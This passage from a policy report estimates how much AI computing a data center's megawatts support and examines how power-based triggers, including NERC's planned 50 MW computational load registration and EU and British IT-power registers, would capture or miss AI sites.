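Utilities can't do this because, as Abreu notes, operators generally don't tell them what types of computing they run. Operators may not fully know either. A company that rents out space may know how much power each tenant uses but not what the tenant's software does, and a cloud company may have thousands of customers sharing its chips. Epoch AI says even after analyzing a data center thoroughly, it sometimes doesn't know who uses the site or how much of it they use.

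The consequences of a label also give operators a reason to apply it dishonestly. A developer could call the same load AI to get faster permits under the executive order, or general cloud computing to stay off a register.

It is easier to check what equipment a data center has than what the equipment is used for. A rule could count the power supplied to racks that hold AI accelerators, whatever software they run. Inspectors could compare the operator's figure with purchase records and the installed racks. The count would include some accelerators that run scientific simulations or render films, but the overcount would be small at most large AI sites.

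Rack power alone is a rougher test. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium bill uses 20 kilowatts per rack as one sign of AI. Donnellan and colleagues found that only 24% of respondents had any racks of 30 kilowatts or more, so dense racks are still unusual. About 60% of respondents said business software such as databases was driving their densest racks, and only about 21% named generative AI training. AI training and scientific computing are the most common drivers only above 50 kilowatts. A 20-kilowatt test would therefore include a fair number of sites whose densest racks have little to do with AI.

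A register could use facility load as the trigger without first separating out cooling, overhead and non-AI computing. Every operator could then be asked for its IT load and how much of that goes to AI servers and their supporting IT equipment. The operator of the hypothetical site would report a facility load of 70 MW, an IT load of 54 MW and an AI load of roughly 43 MW, while the operator of a bitcoin mine would enter zero for AI load. If the mine later installed accelerators, its operator would have to update that figure, even if the site's total load stayed the same.

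## How much computing a megawatt supports, and why the answer keeps rising

An AI load of 43 MW is still a quantity of electricity. To find out what the hypothetical site could train or run, an authority has to convert it into computing speed:

computing speed = peak draw ÷ PUE × AI share × FLOP/s per watt

The first three terms give the AI load. The last term depends on the chips and their servers and rises with almost every new generation of hardware.

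Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.3 kW per chip including the server's other parts. At that rate, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Each H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so one watt supports about 7.7 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The site's 43 MW could therefore power about 33,000 H100s with a combined speed of 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

An official who knew only the contract's 100 MW figure and divided it by 1.3 kW per H100 would get 77,000 H100s. This would be an overcount by a factor of 2.3, because the contract also covers unused capacity, overhead and non-AI computing.

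Published estimates of the power per chip differ a little. Koopmanschap and Barten round it to 1 kW, which would mean 43,000 H100s at the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for network switches and other shared equipment raises the 1.3 kW figure to about 1.5 kW and lowers the count to 29,000.

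Uncertainty about the AI load matters more. If that load is between 30 and 53 MW, the site could power 23,000 to 41,000 H100s. The operator may also own more chips than the peak indicates, since the site's 80 MW of installed capacity corresponds to about 38,000 H100s.

A bigger mistake is to use an efficiency figure for the chip alone. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt, counting only the chip's own power. Multiplying that by the site's whole 70 MW gives 9.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, three times the correct answer. Chips account for only about 40% of the power in AI data centers, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

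### Newer chips and number formats

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and Epoch AI notes that AI developers have been moving to shorter formats. The H100's 10^15 FLOP/s is its speed with 16-bit numbers, and it reaches 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents in 8-bit format because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs use that format.

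In its data sheets, Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a technique that skips some of the calculations. Epoch AI halves those figures because most AI work doesn't benefit from the technique. An operator and an official could therefore read the same data sheet and arrive at speeds that differ by a factor of two, even if they agreed on the number format.

A company filing provides unusually good data on the power use of newer chips. It covers Colossus 2, the second Memphis data center of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing lists about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors at 210 MW, followed by 110,000 of the newer GB300s at 220 MW. Epoch AI believes these figures are for server power, which would mean 1.9 kW per GB200 and 2.0 kW per GB300. For Google's TPU v7, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 125,600 chips and 210 MW of IT power at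 the Lake Mariner site, or about 1.5 kW per chip without the 14% for shared equipment.

The table combines these power figures with the manufacturers' speeds, excluding sparsity, to show what the hypothetical site could do with its 43 MW.

| Chip | Power per chip, including server | Chips in 43 MW | 16-bit FLOP/s | 8-bit FLOP/s | 4-bit FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.3 kW | 33,000 | 3.3 × 10^19 | 6.5 × 10^19 | None listed |
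| Nvidia GB200 | 1.9 kW | 22,500 | 5.6 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 2.3 × 10^20 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.0 kW | 21,500 | 5.4 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 3.2 × 10^20 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1.5 kW | 29,000 | 6.8 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^20 | None listed |

If the operator replaced its H100s with GB300s, the site's 8-bit speed would rise by about 65% with no change in metered power. The GB300 is slightly less efficient than the GB200 in the 8-bit and 16-bit formats because Nvidia concentrated its improvements on 4-bit arithmetic. If the site could use 4-bit numbers, it would run five times as fast as it did with H100s and 8-bit numbers. Sites that mostly run finished models are more likely to benefit, since short formats work better for running models than for training them.

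The number format used to measure a site's speed can affect whether it exceeds a computing threshold, such as the 10^20 operations per second in President Biden's executive order. In 16-bit format, the hypothetical site would reach a third of the threshold with H100s and about half with GB300s. In 8-bit format, the GB300s would put it just over the threshold.

### Different chips on the same megawatts

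Sites with chips of a similar age can also differ widely. The table shows Epoch AI's late-November 2026 estimates for the five largest AI data centers by power, and an estimate from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* for a Chinese site.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
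| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle has about a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing. It uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, while Abilene relies heavily on Nvidia's GB300s. A register that ranked sites by megawatts would put these two in the wrong order.

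The gap between American and Chinese sites is larger. Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips, which need much more power for the same work. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend processors, delivers around 300 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit format at a peak load of about 559 kW. That is 5.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s per watt, about 70% of an H100 server's figure and 40% of a GB200 server's.

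An agreement that set the same power limit for the United States and China, as Albert Wenger's proposal might, would currently allow the United States more computing. At the current efficiency of Abilene and Horinger, a gigawatt of IT power supports about 1.24 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 480,000 in China. China would have good reason to object, and the United States would have reason to worry that the same limit would allow China more computing once Chinese chips caught up.

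The problem also exists within one country, though it is milder. Depending on the chips, the hypothetical site's 43 MW could support about 20,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency or 60,000 at Lake Mariner's. To narrow that range, an authority has to ask which chips the site uses, because measuring the power more precisely wouldn't help.

### How fast a fixed limit loosens

If computing per watt grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed number of megawatts supports *g^t* times as much computing after *t* years. Scher and Thiergart cite growth by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, the computing possible under a fixed power limit grows tenfold when 1.6^t = 10, so t = log 10 ÷ log 1.6, or about 4.9 years.

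If the computing a megawatt supports grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, a 100 MW limit would have to fall to 10 MW in 4.9 years to keep the amount of computing it allows constant.

Epoch AI's current estimate of the improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware is lower, at roughly 40% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 6.8 years. An older Epoch AI analysis, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that the efficiency of machine learning chips doubled only every three years. The next table shows what each rate would mean for a limit that started at 100 MW.

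| Growth in computing per watt | Time for a tenfold increase | Equivalent limit after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 years (26% a year) | 10 years | 79 MW | 50 MW | 31 MW |
| 40% a year | 6.8 years | 71 MW | 36 MW | 19 MW |
| 60% a year | 4.9 years | 63 MW | 24 MW | 10 MW |

Number formats probably explain much of the uncertainty about how fast computing per watt is rising. Epoch AI found that the raw speed of AI chips has risen by around 20% a year, with further gains from circuits specialized for AI and from shorter number formats. Between the H100 and the GB300, which reached customers about three years apart, computing per watt rose by about 18% a year in 8-bit format, or about 70% a year if the GB300 is credited with its 4-bit speed.

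A rate of 60% a year is therefore plausible only if developers keep finding ways to use shorter numbers. They can't do that indefinitely, because a 4-bit format leaves little to cut. For training, 40% seems a safer assumption.

The growth of the largest data centers gives a rough check. The record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, while the record for IT power has doubled every ten months. Computing has therefore grown about 3.3-fold a year and power about 2.3-fold, which implies a 1.4-fold annual rise in computing per megawatt, although the two trends come from separate analyses.

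Projections for planned sites suggest that the rise will continue. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by early 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from November, lists Hyperion's planned IT power as 1,632 MW. Together, these figures imply about 2,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt, nearly twice the current figure for Abilene, though Epoch AI made the two projections five months apart.

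Efficiency gains reach an existing site only when its operator buys new chips. A register could be accurate when a site opens and badly out of date a few years later. Utility records might not show the change, as with a converted bitcoin mine. If the hypothetical site registered with 33,000 H100s and later switched to GB300s, its entry would list fewer chips and the same megawatts, but the site would have considerably more computing capacity.

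### Better algorithms

Even a limit that kept pace with hardware would not hold AI capabilities constant, because developers also learn to do more with each operation. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that this algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. In their example, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. The servers' power draw would fall from 13 MW to 1.3 MW without any improvement in the chips.

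The two effects multiply. If algorithms improve threefold a year and computing per watt improves 1.6-fold, the power needed to train a model of a given capability falls 4.8-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. A training run that needed 100 MW would need about 1 MW three years later, assuming it took the same time and both trends continued. If computing per watt improved 1.4-fold a year instead, the run would need about 1.3 MW.

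These are extrapolations from average rates, and progress on a particular kind of model could be much faster or slower. Scher and Thiergart expect that automating AI research could speed up algorithmic progress. For models already in use, the IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year because of improvements in both software and hardware. A site that stays at 43 MW can therefore do many more simple tasks each year, although users are also turning to more demanding ones.

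An authority could adjust a megawatt limit for chip efficiency using published specifications. Adjusting it for better algorithms would be much harder, because companies keep many of their methods secret and the gains vary from task to task.

### Computing thresholds in megawatts

Several proposals for AI treaties set thresholds in computing speed, which the same method can convert into power. Besides the limit of 16 H100-equivalents from Scher and colleagues, Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a license above 10^17 FLOP/s and prohibit clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would set these thresholds at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

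The table gives the server power at each threshold. The H100 column uses 16-bit speeds. At a PUE of 1.3, the whole facility would draw about 30% more.

| Threshold | What happens above it | H100s | GB300s, 16-bit | GB300s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | Monitoring | 20 kW | 13 kW | 13 kW |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | License (*A Narrow Path*) | 130 kW | 80 kW | 40 kW |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | License (*Keep the Future Human*) | 1.3 MW | 0.8 MW | 0.4 MW |
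| 10^19 FLOP/s | Prohibition (*A Narrow Path*) | 13 MW | 8 MW | 4 MW |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Prohibition (*Keep the Future Human*); reporting (Biden's order) | 130 MW | 80 MW | 40 MW |

Clusters at the three lowest thresholds need far less than 10 MW, the size at which outside detection starts to weaken. A cluster at the 10^19 threshold needs slightly more than 10 MW if it uses H100s, but less if it uses GB300s. Only a 10^20 cluster needs well over 10 MW. If efficiency grew by 40% a year from the H100's arrival in 2022, even that cluster would need less than 10 MW by about 2030.

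An advantage of setting the threshold in H100-equivalents rather than FLOP/s is that it barely depends on the number format, provided that officials use the same format for the H100 and the chip they compare with it. The GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in either 8-bit or 16-bit format, so 16 H100-equivalents come to about six GB300s either way.

A power trigger at the levels in American bills couldn't enforce the lower computing thresholds. A site with a facility load just under 50 MW, a PUE of 1.3 and only GB300s would not have to register, even though its 16-bit speed would be about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 480 times the licensing threshold in *A Narrow Path*.

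Limits on total training computation are harder to convert into megawatts, because a small site can do the work of a large one if it has enough time. When estimating training costs, Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and chips that run at half their maximum speed. On those assumptions, the hypothetical site's 33,000 H100s would reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP in about eight and a half hours. A hundred H100s drawing 130 kW would take just under four months.

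Recent frontier training runs involve around 10^26 operations, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*. The hypothetical site could complete one in about five weeks if it devoted all its AI chips to the job. Its peak draw would be 70 MW, under the 75 MW threshold in Texas Senate Bill 6.

Operators can also spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centers of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, too little to reach an American power trigger. Scher and Thiergart think a government trying to evade a treaty could easily afford such a run even if splitting it added 30% to the cost.

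A company has much less reason to pay that premium just to stay off a register. Commercial developers may still divide training among sites to get enough power, but those sites would be large. Epoch AI describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites averaging more than 800 MW each. It expects developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts before turning to decentralized training.

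### The largest sites are growing too

Leading developers have so far used efficiency gains to do more computing, and have bought more electricity as well. Training computation for frontier language models is growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, much faster than chips are becoming more efficient. Efficiency gains would matter most to a power trigger if developers used them to save electricity.

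The largest site's power has therefore risen despite better chips, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Colossus 2 now has 1,246 MW of IT power, 25 times a 50 MW trigger. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, would have about 2,263 MW in 2028.

This growth could slow for lack of money, chips or power, but it would have to reverse dramatically for the leading sites to fall below 50 MW. Ostrovsky notes that training a frontier model could require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, while the largest American power plant generates around 7 gigawatts. Developers that couldn't get enough power at one site would probably connect several very large sites, each of which would still have to register.

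Scher and Thiergart describe a related "performance effect," in which the organizations with the most computing can still build the most capable systems when chips and algorithms improve for everyone. If a register is meant to identify the sites behind the most advanced AI at any given time, a fixed megawatt trigger could work for many years. It might even include more sites than the authority needs.

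The loosening matters if the authority also wants to know who can match an existing capability. A level of computing that only a few companies can afford today may later fit in an ordinary data center, and a model doesn't become less dangerous when the leading companies build a better one.

Colossus 1, where xAI trained its Grok 4 model, has the computing power of about 280,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's data. At Abilene's current efficiency, that much computing needs about 226 MW of IT power. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the same amount will need only 50 MW in about four and a half years. Better algorithms would let a site below 50 MW train a model as capable as Grok 4 considerably sooner.

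## The North American plan to register computational loads of 50 MW or more

To keep the grid reliable, North American grid regulators plan to register the owners and operators of computational loads of 50 MW or more, whether the computers run AI, ordinary cloud services or cryptocurrency mining. As of early December 2026, the plan still needs federal approval, so no data center has to register yet.

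### How NERC and FERC divide the work

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes technical standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviews them. Once FERC approves a standard, either body can enforce it in the United States. FERC can also order NERC to draft a standard on a particular subject. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act establishes this arrangement. According to ERCOT's *NERC Update* (2026), NERC's authority covers every user, owner and operator of the bulk power system (roughly, the power plants and high-voltage lines) outside Alaska and Hawaii. That includes Texas, where FERC has little authority over rates.

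Registration notifies a company that it must follow NERC's standards. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) explains that regional bodies do the day-to-day work and that there is an exception process. Until now, NERC has had no category for data centers, so it has had to deal with them through the companies that supply their power.

In May 2026, NERC issued an alert at its highest level, with 30 questions about large computational loads. Grid operators, planners and transmission companies had to answer by August 3. But NERC alerts can't oblige anyone to take the actions they recommend, and this one didn't go to the data centers themselves.

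### Data centers that dropped off the grid together

Grids are built to survive short circuits. When a tree falls on a power line, automatic switches isolate the damaged section within a fraction of a second, and the voltage nearby dips and recovers. Most equipment keeps running through the dip, but data centers often switch to batteries and then to diesel generators. Uptime Institute's *Draft grid rules position data centers as active grid participants* (2026) notes that operators program many sites to disconnect rapidly when voltage or frequency is disturbed.

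A data center may disconnect from the grid during a fault to protect its computers, and one site doing so causes little trouble. But dozens of sites near the same fault can disconnect at once. Power plants then produce more electricity than is being used, which raises the grid's frequency and voltage. If these rise far enough, other equipment shuts down to prevent damage, and the disturbance can spread.

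The grid's loss of load from 60 Virginia data centers in July 2024 was an early warning. In January 2025, NERC published a review of simultaneous load losses, and in January 2026 it published another on cryptocurrency mines. Disturbances in Virginia and Texas, together with the rapid growth of data centers, led NERC to announce in February 2026 that it would extend its programs to large loads.

A much larger event followed on July 22, 2026, after a fault on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line in the area served by the utility Dominion. PJM's load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, according to figures from PJM's review in Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). The loss of almost 3,800 MW equals the load of about 76 data centers of 50 MW each. The protective switches had cleared the fault normally, so the data centers' reaction disturbed the grid far more than the fault did. Howland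 (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that it was the largest such event in PJM's history.

PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 minutes NERC allows, and reported no significant effect on reliability. But it also recorded large swings in voltage and frequency, and the chair of its operating committee said the data centers were too sensitive to voltage and disconnected too early.

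These events directly support a "ride-through" rule, which would require data centers to stay connected during brief voltage dips. They support registration indirectly, because NERC can't impose such a rule on companies it hasn't registered, and grid planners can't predict the next event unless they know how each site's protective equipment is set.

### How the draft changed between April and August

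NERC published its first draft of the registration criteria on April 1, 2026, and a heavily revised one on August 19.

| Test | April draft | August draft |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At least 20 MW of aggregate connected load | At least 50 MW of total connected load |
| Voltage | At least 60 kV | At least 100 kV |
| Connections counted | A single point of interconnection | One or more points of connection |
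| Computing | At least 1 MW | Site "primarily contains" IT infrastructure |
| Who registers | The end user of the power for computing, or a company that hosts end users | The site's owner and its operator, as separate categories |

NERC (2026) says it revised the criteria in response to comments on the April draft. According to ERCOT, NERC wanted to exclude sites with only a trivial amount of computing, but the April draft's threshold of 1 MW of computing was low for that purpose. A 60 MW car factory with a 2 MW server room would have had to register as a computational load. The August draft instead bases the test on the site's main purpose, and lists software services, AI training and deployment, cryptocurrency mining and other data center work.

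These definitions are easy to misstate, and NERC misstated its own when it summarized the April draft. Its June slides described the threshold as 20 MW of "aggregated computational load", but the draft counted all connected load and required only 1 MW of computing. The car factory would have been exempt under the summary but not under the draft.

The August draft also counts the total load across all of a site's connections, much as FERC's suggested definition for PJM does. Otherwise, a site could avoid registration by splitting its load among several connections, and the higher size limit would have let larger sites do so.

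The new voltage limit matches the 100 kV threshold that NERC generally uses to decide which grid equipment its standards cover, which is probably one reason it was chosen. The limit also excludes sites on 69 kV lines, which the April draft would have included.

Owners and operators register separately because the company that owns a data center's building and transformers may hire another to run it. For example, the owner can replace a faulty protection setting, while the operator has to answer calls when the grid has problems. PJM's July presentation, *Project 2026-02 Computational Load* (2026), shows that NERC already expected to register them separately. According to the presentation, the registration rules should identify the facilities that pose a risk and the companies responsible for reducing it, while the standards say what those companies must do.

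Both drafts count connected load, which includes cooling. Of the five ways to measure a site's megawatts, this is probably closest to installed capacity. The hypothetical data center with a 100 MW contract and 80 MW of equipment would therefore count as 80 MW and have to register. If it had only 40 MW of equipment, its owner could argue that it didn't have to register yet, even though its contract was for 100 MW.

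### What a 50 MW limit covers

The best explanation for the higher size limit is that it leaves out little load. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation by an employee of the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy, lists 41,827 MW of active data center load in the United States and another 37,675 MW expected by the end of 2027, for a total of 79,502 MW. The figures combine responses to NERC's alerts with a commercial database of data centers.

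| Limit | Load covered | Share of total | Load left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW at 100 kV | 68,228 MW | 86% | 11,274 MW |
| 75 MW | 63,960 MW | 80% | 15,542 MW |

If each site that the lower limit adds has a load between 50 and 75 MW, the extra 4,268 MW comes from roughly 57 to 85 sites, a small addition for a regulator that would already be registering several hundred. The whole register would cover 68,228 MW, so with a minimum of 50 MW per site it could include at most about 1,360 sites. The real number should be much lower because many campuses are far larger than 50 MW.

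Registering sites below 50 MW would take more work for each megawatt gained. If the remaining 11,274 MW were all at such sites, there would be at least 226 of them, and probably many more, since plenty of data centers use only a few megawatts. A grid regulator has good reason to stop at 50 MW, because a fault that disconnected only small sites would usually be easier to handle. An AI regulator couldn't rely on the same reasoning, because the 14% left out doesn't show how much AI computing is at those sites or who controls it.

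The 86% figure is also partly a forecast, because nearly half of the total load was not yet online. Developers often build later or smaller than they plan. New sites tend to be larger than old ones, so if many are delayed, the covered share at the end of 2027 will probably be somewhat below 86%.

Texas already applies its own large-load rules at 75 MW, regardless of voltage and to data centers and factories alike. A 60 MW data center in Texas could therefore fall below the state's threshold and still have to register with NERC.

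### From FERC's order to the November filing

NERC had already planned to finish its first standards by the end of 2026. In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued on July 16, six days before the large Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to file the standards by December 31 and said it expected the registration criteria by the same date. FERC also wants a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. It agreed with NERC that action was urgent and wrote that the problem needed more certainty than voluntary deadlines could provide.

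This order would lead to a single national set of duties for data centers themselves. It is separate from the orders on connecting large loads that FERC sent to six grid operators in June, which concern each operator's rates and procedures.

The schedule was tight. NERC took comments on the August drafts for 30 days, and companies that wanted to vote on the standards had to join the ballot pool by September 3. In a letter to industry chief executives, NERC's chief, Jim Robb, cited the July event and urged them to approve the standards on the first ballot. The ballot did not cover the registration criteria, for which NERC collected comments by email and then needed approval from its board and from FERC.

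Patel (2026), in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, reported that the standards passed their final ballot in October. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, confirmed that the limits were still 50 MW and 100 kV at that point. According to Patel, NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, well before the deadline, and PJM submitted a separate proposal.

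Brinckman estimated in August that FERC would approve the package in the first quarter of 2027. FERC asked for these rules and has agreed that they are urgent, so it is unlikely to reject the idea of registration, though it could still ask for changes. Its approval would apply only in the United States. In Canada, federal and provincial regulators have their own procedures for adopting NERC's standards.

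### What registrants would have to do

The August drafts contain three standards for registered data centers. The standards mostly adapt rules that already apply to power plants and transmission companies. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation by an ERCOT employee, summarizes them.

**Studies and modeling (CLO-001).** Grid planners must study how each new computational load would affect the grid, and the owner must cooperate. The owner also has to supply data for computer models of the grid. At a minimum, these data cover:

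- the settings that determine when the site disconnects, how it behaves during a disturbance and how it recovers;
- the amount or percentage of IT infrastructure at the site;
- the expected uses or behavior of that infrastructure.

The owner must update the data at least every 13 months, after commissioning to record what was built, and whenever the site makes a "qualified change". The regional planner defines this term and publishes the definition. The owner must also document that the model matches the equipment in service.

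**Operations and communication (CLO-002).** Site owners and operators must give grid operators the data they need to monitor the system in real time, and site owners must follow the grid operators' instructions. Site operators must keep a working line of communication and train their staff to take spoken instructions. A site that has dealt with its utility mainly through bills and contracts would therefore need someone ready to respond in an emergency.

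**Protection and recording (CLO-003).** Owners must have a process for choosing the settings of their protective equipment and must record when their circuit breakers operate. Whoever owns the main transformer supplying a site must install instruments that record faults and other disturbances there, and must provide the recordings on request. With these records, investigators could reconstruct which sites disconnected, and in what order, after an event like the one in July 2026.

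None of the three standards requires a data center to stay connected during a voltage dip, although disconnections during dips prompted the effort. NERC left the technical limits for a second phase because they are still evolving and may need to differ by region. Registration and data collection come first partly because they are easier to agree on. A working group has drafted a request for a ride-through standard, whose drafters will have to decide how to treat cooling equipment and sites that are already running. Other requests would make operators report unexpected disconnections and investigate their causes.

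The burden is still considerable for companies new to this system. Even the April draft led the law firm Steptoe to warn data center developers, in *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, about compliance costs and a substantial risk of FERC enforcement. A register that required only an annual form would be much less burdensome.

### What an AI regulator would still not know

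NERC's plan would give the government a better list of large computing companies than it has now. It would identify the owner and operator of each qualifying site, and the modeling data would describe the site's size and IT equipment. But NERC registers organizations rather than individual sites, so a company with ten data centers could appear as a single owner. An AI regulator would therefore need the underlying site data as well as the list of registrants.

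The requirement to state expected uses is the most interesting part for AI oversight. An honest answer would probably distinguish AI training from cryptocurrency mining, which matters to grid planners because the two affect the grid differently. It could also reveal a mine's conversion to AI within 13 months, which utility records might not show.

The answer could still be very general. "AI training and cloud services" would help a planner choose a load model, but an AI regulator couldn't learn from it how much of the load serves each. The planners who receive the data have no particular reason to check a claim about software if the site's electrical behavior matches the model.

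For the hypothetical data center in its second year, the comparison looks like this:

| What an AI regulator might ask | What the NERC data would probably show |
|---|---|
| Who owns and runs the site? | The owner and the operator |
| How large is it? | 80 MW of connected load |
| How much is computing equipment? | The amount or percentage of IT infrastructure |
| What is it for? | A general description, such as AI and cloud computing |
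| How much power goes to AI? | Not the 43 MW figure, unless a planner asked for it |
| Which chips does it have, and how many? | No answer |
| Who rents the computers? | No answer |
| Which models do they train or run? | No answer |

The question about chips matters most for estimating computing speed, which new chips can raise without adding megawatts. An owner who replaced H100s with GB300s would have to report the switch promptly only if it met the planner's definition of a qualified change. That definition will presumably depend on electrical behavior, so the owner might report new power supplies without mentioning the chips.

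The August draft is more likely than the April draft to miss tenants. The April definition covered end users that received power for computing, which might have included an AI company that rented a whole building. The August definition covers only the companies that own or operate the site. This makes sense for the grid, because those companies control the breakers and protection settings, but the company training a model may not own or operate the site.

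The recording instruments measure fast enough to capture a disturbance, so they might also capture the power swings of a training run, although they weren't designed to. However, batteries and other tenants' loads could hide the pattern at the main transformer.

An AI regulator would also need permission to use the data. The modeling data go to the companies and organizations that plan the grid, to help them keep it reliable. FERC and NERC have no obvious reason under Section 215 to ask about model developers or chip counts that don't affect the grid. Congress could let an AI authority see the records or ask the same companies its own questions, which would be simpler than building a new list of large sites.

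### Sites that would escape

Some important AI sites would stay outside the plan even if every company complied. The table compares five invented sites under the two drafts.

| Site | April draft | August draft |
|---|---|---|
| 60 MW bitcoin mine on a 138 kV line | Registers | Registers |
| 49 MW AI data center on a 138 kV line | Registers | Exempt |
| 60 MW AI data center on a 69 kV line | Registers | Probably exempt |
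| 60 MW factory with 15 MW of AI servers, on a 138 kV line | Registers | Exempt |
| 200 MW AI data center with no grid connection | Exempt | Exempt |

The 49 MW data center could hold about 29,000 H100s at a PUE of 1.3 if it ran nothing else. The factory's 15 MW of servers could hold another 11,500. Most factories don't have servers like these, but companies do look for industrial sites with spare power. The word "primarily" is also open to interpretation, because the definition gives no percentage and doesn't specify what to measure. By electricity use, the factory is clearly not a data center, but a site split evenly between smelting and computing would be harder to classify.

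The voltage test is ambiguous. The August draft covers a site "supplied through electrical equipment" connected at 100 kV or more, but doesn't explicitly require the data center itself to connect at that voltage. Many data centers take power at a lower voltage from a neighboring utility substation that connects to the high-voltage line. The drafters probably meant to include such sites, since CLO-003 accounts for the possibility that a utility owns a site's main transformer. But nearly all grid power passes through equipment above 100 kV at some point, so a test that reached any distance upstream would exclude almost nobody. Whether the 60 MW site on a 69 kV line is exempt depends on how far upstream the test reaches.

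Because the draft counts total connected load, a data center shouldn't be able to subtract its own generation, although PJM's netting rules allow this. A site with no grid connection is exempt at any size, because the definition covers only sites supplied through equipment connected to the bulk power system. If its owner later added a grid connection for backup, the site could come under the rules even with no new computers.

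## European and British registers based on IT power

The European Union's reporting duty and the one Britain plans are both based on the power for a data center's IT equipment, whatever its source. A large data center therefore couldn't avoid them by running on its own gas turbines, though it could stay off NERC's register that way, since that register covers only sites supplied from the grid. Both duties also start at much smaller sizes than the American rules.

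The EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report on each large data center every year. The European Commission's 2024 regulation applies this duty to sites with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts (kW). Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 set the threshold for its national register at 300 kW. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover data centers with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt (MW), or 10 MW if they serve only their owner.

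At 1.3 kW per H100, 500 kW is enough for about 385 chips, 1 MW for 770 and 10 MW for 7,700. The EU limit of 500 kW and the lower British limit of 1 MW are both below the 1.3 MW of H100 servers that would need a license under *Keep the Future Human*. No American power trigger is nearly that low.

### How each rule counts megawatts

The law firm DLA Piper (2024) gives the EU's definition of installed IT power demand as the "total power demand of the network(s), servers and storage equipment installed" in the computer rooms. The total therefore excludes cooling. A second power feed or an empty hall doesn't increase it, since neither adds IT equipment. Idle servers count because they are installed.

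That wording doesn't specify whether an operator should add up the ratings on its equipment or use the highest demand it has measured. At a PUE of 1.3, the hypothetical data center with 80 MW of equipment and a peak draw of 70 MW would report about 62 MW of IT power by the first method and 54 MW by the second. It would have to report either way, but two identical sites could appear in the database with different sizes.

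According to Gowling WLG, Britain's definition is based on what the building is designed to support, so a hall designed for 5 MW would count as 5 MW even with no servers installed. The British government's factsheet *Data centres* (2026) describes rated IT load a little differently, as "the power supply to installed IT equipment during normal operation". An operator with an empty hall could cite that description to argue that it didn't have to register yet. The word "rated" favors the design reading, but the guidance will need to clarify which reading applies.

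Germany's act sets its limit by a data center's nonredundant rated connection capacity rather than strictly by IT power. This capacity leaves out duplicate feeds but includes the supply for cooling. In that respect it is closer to NERC's connected load than to the EU definition.

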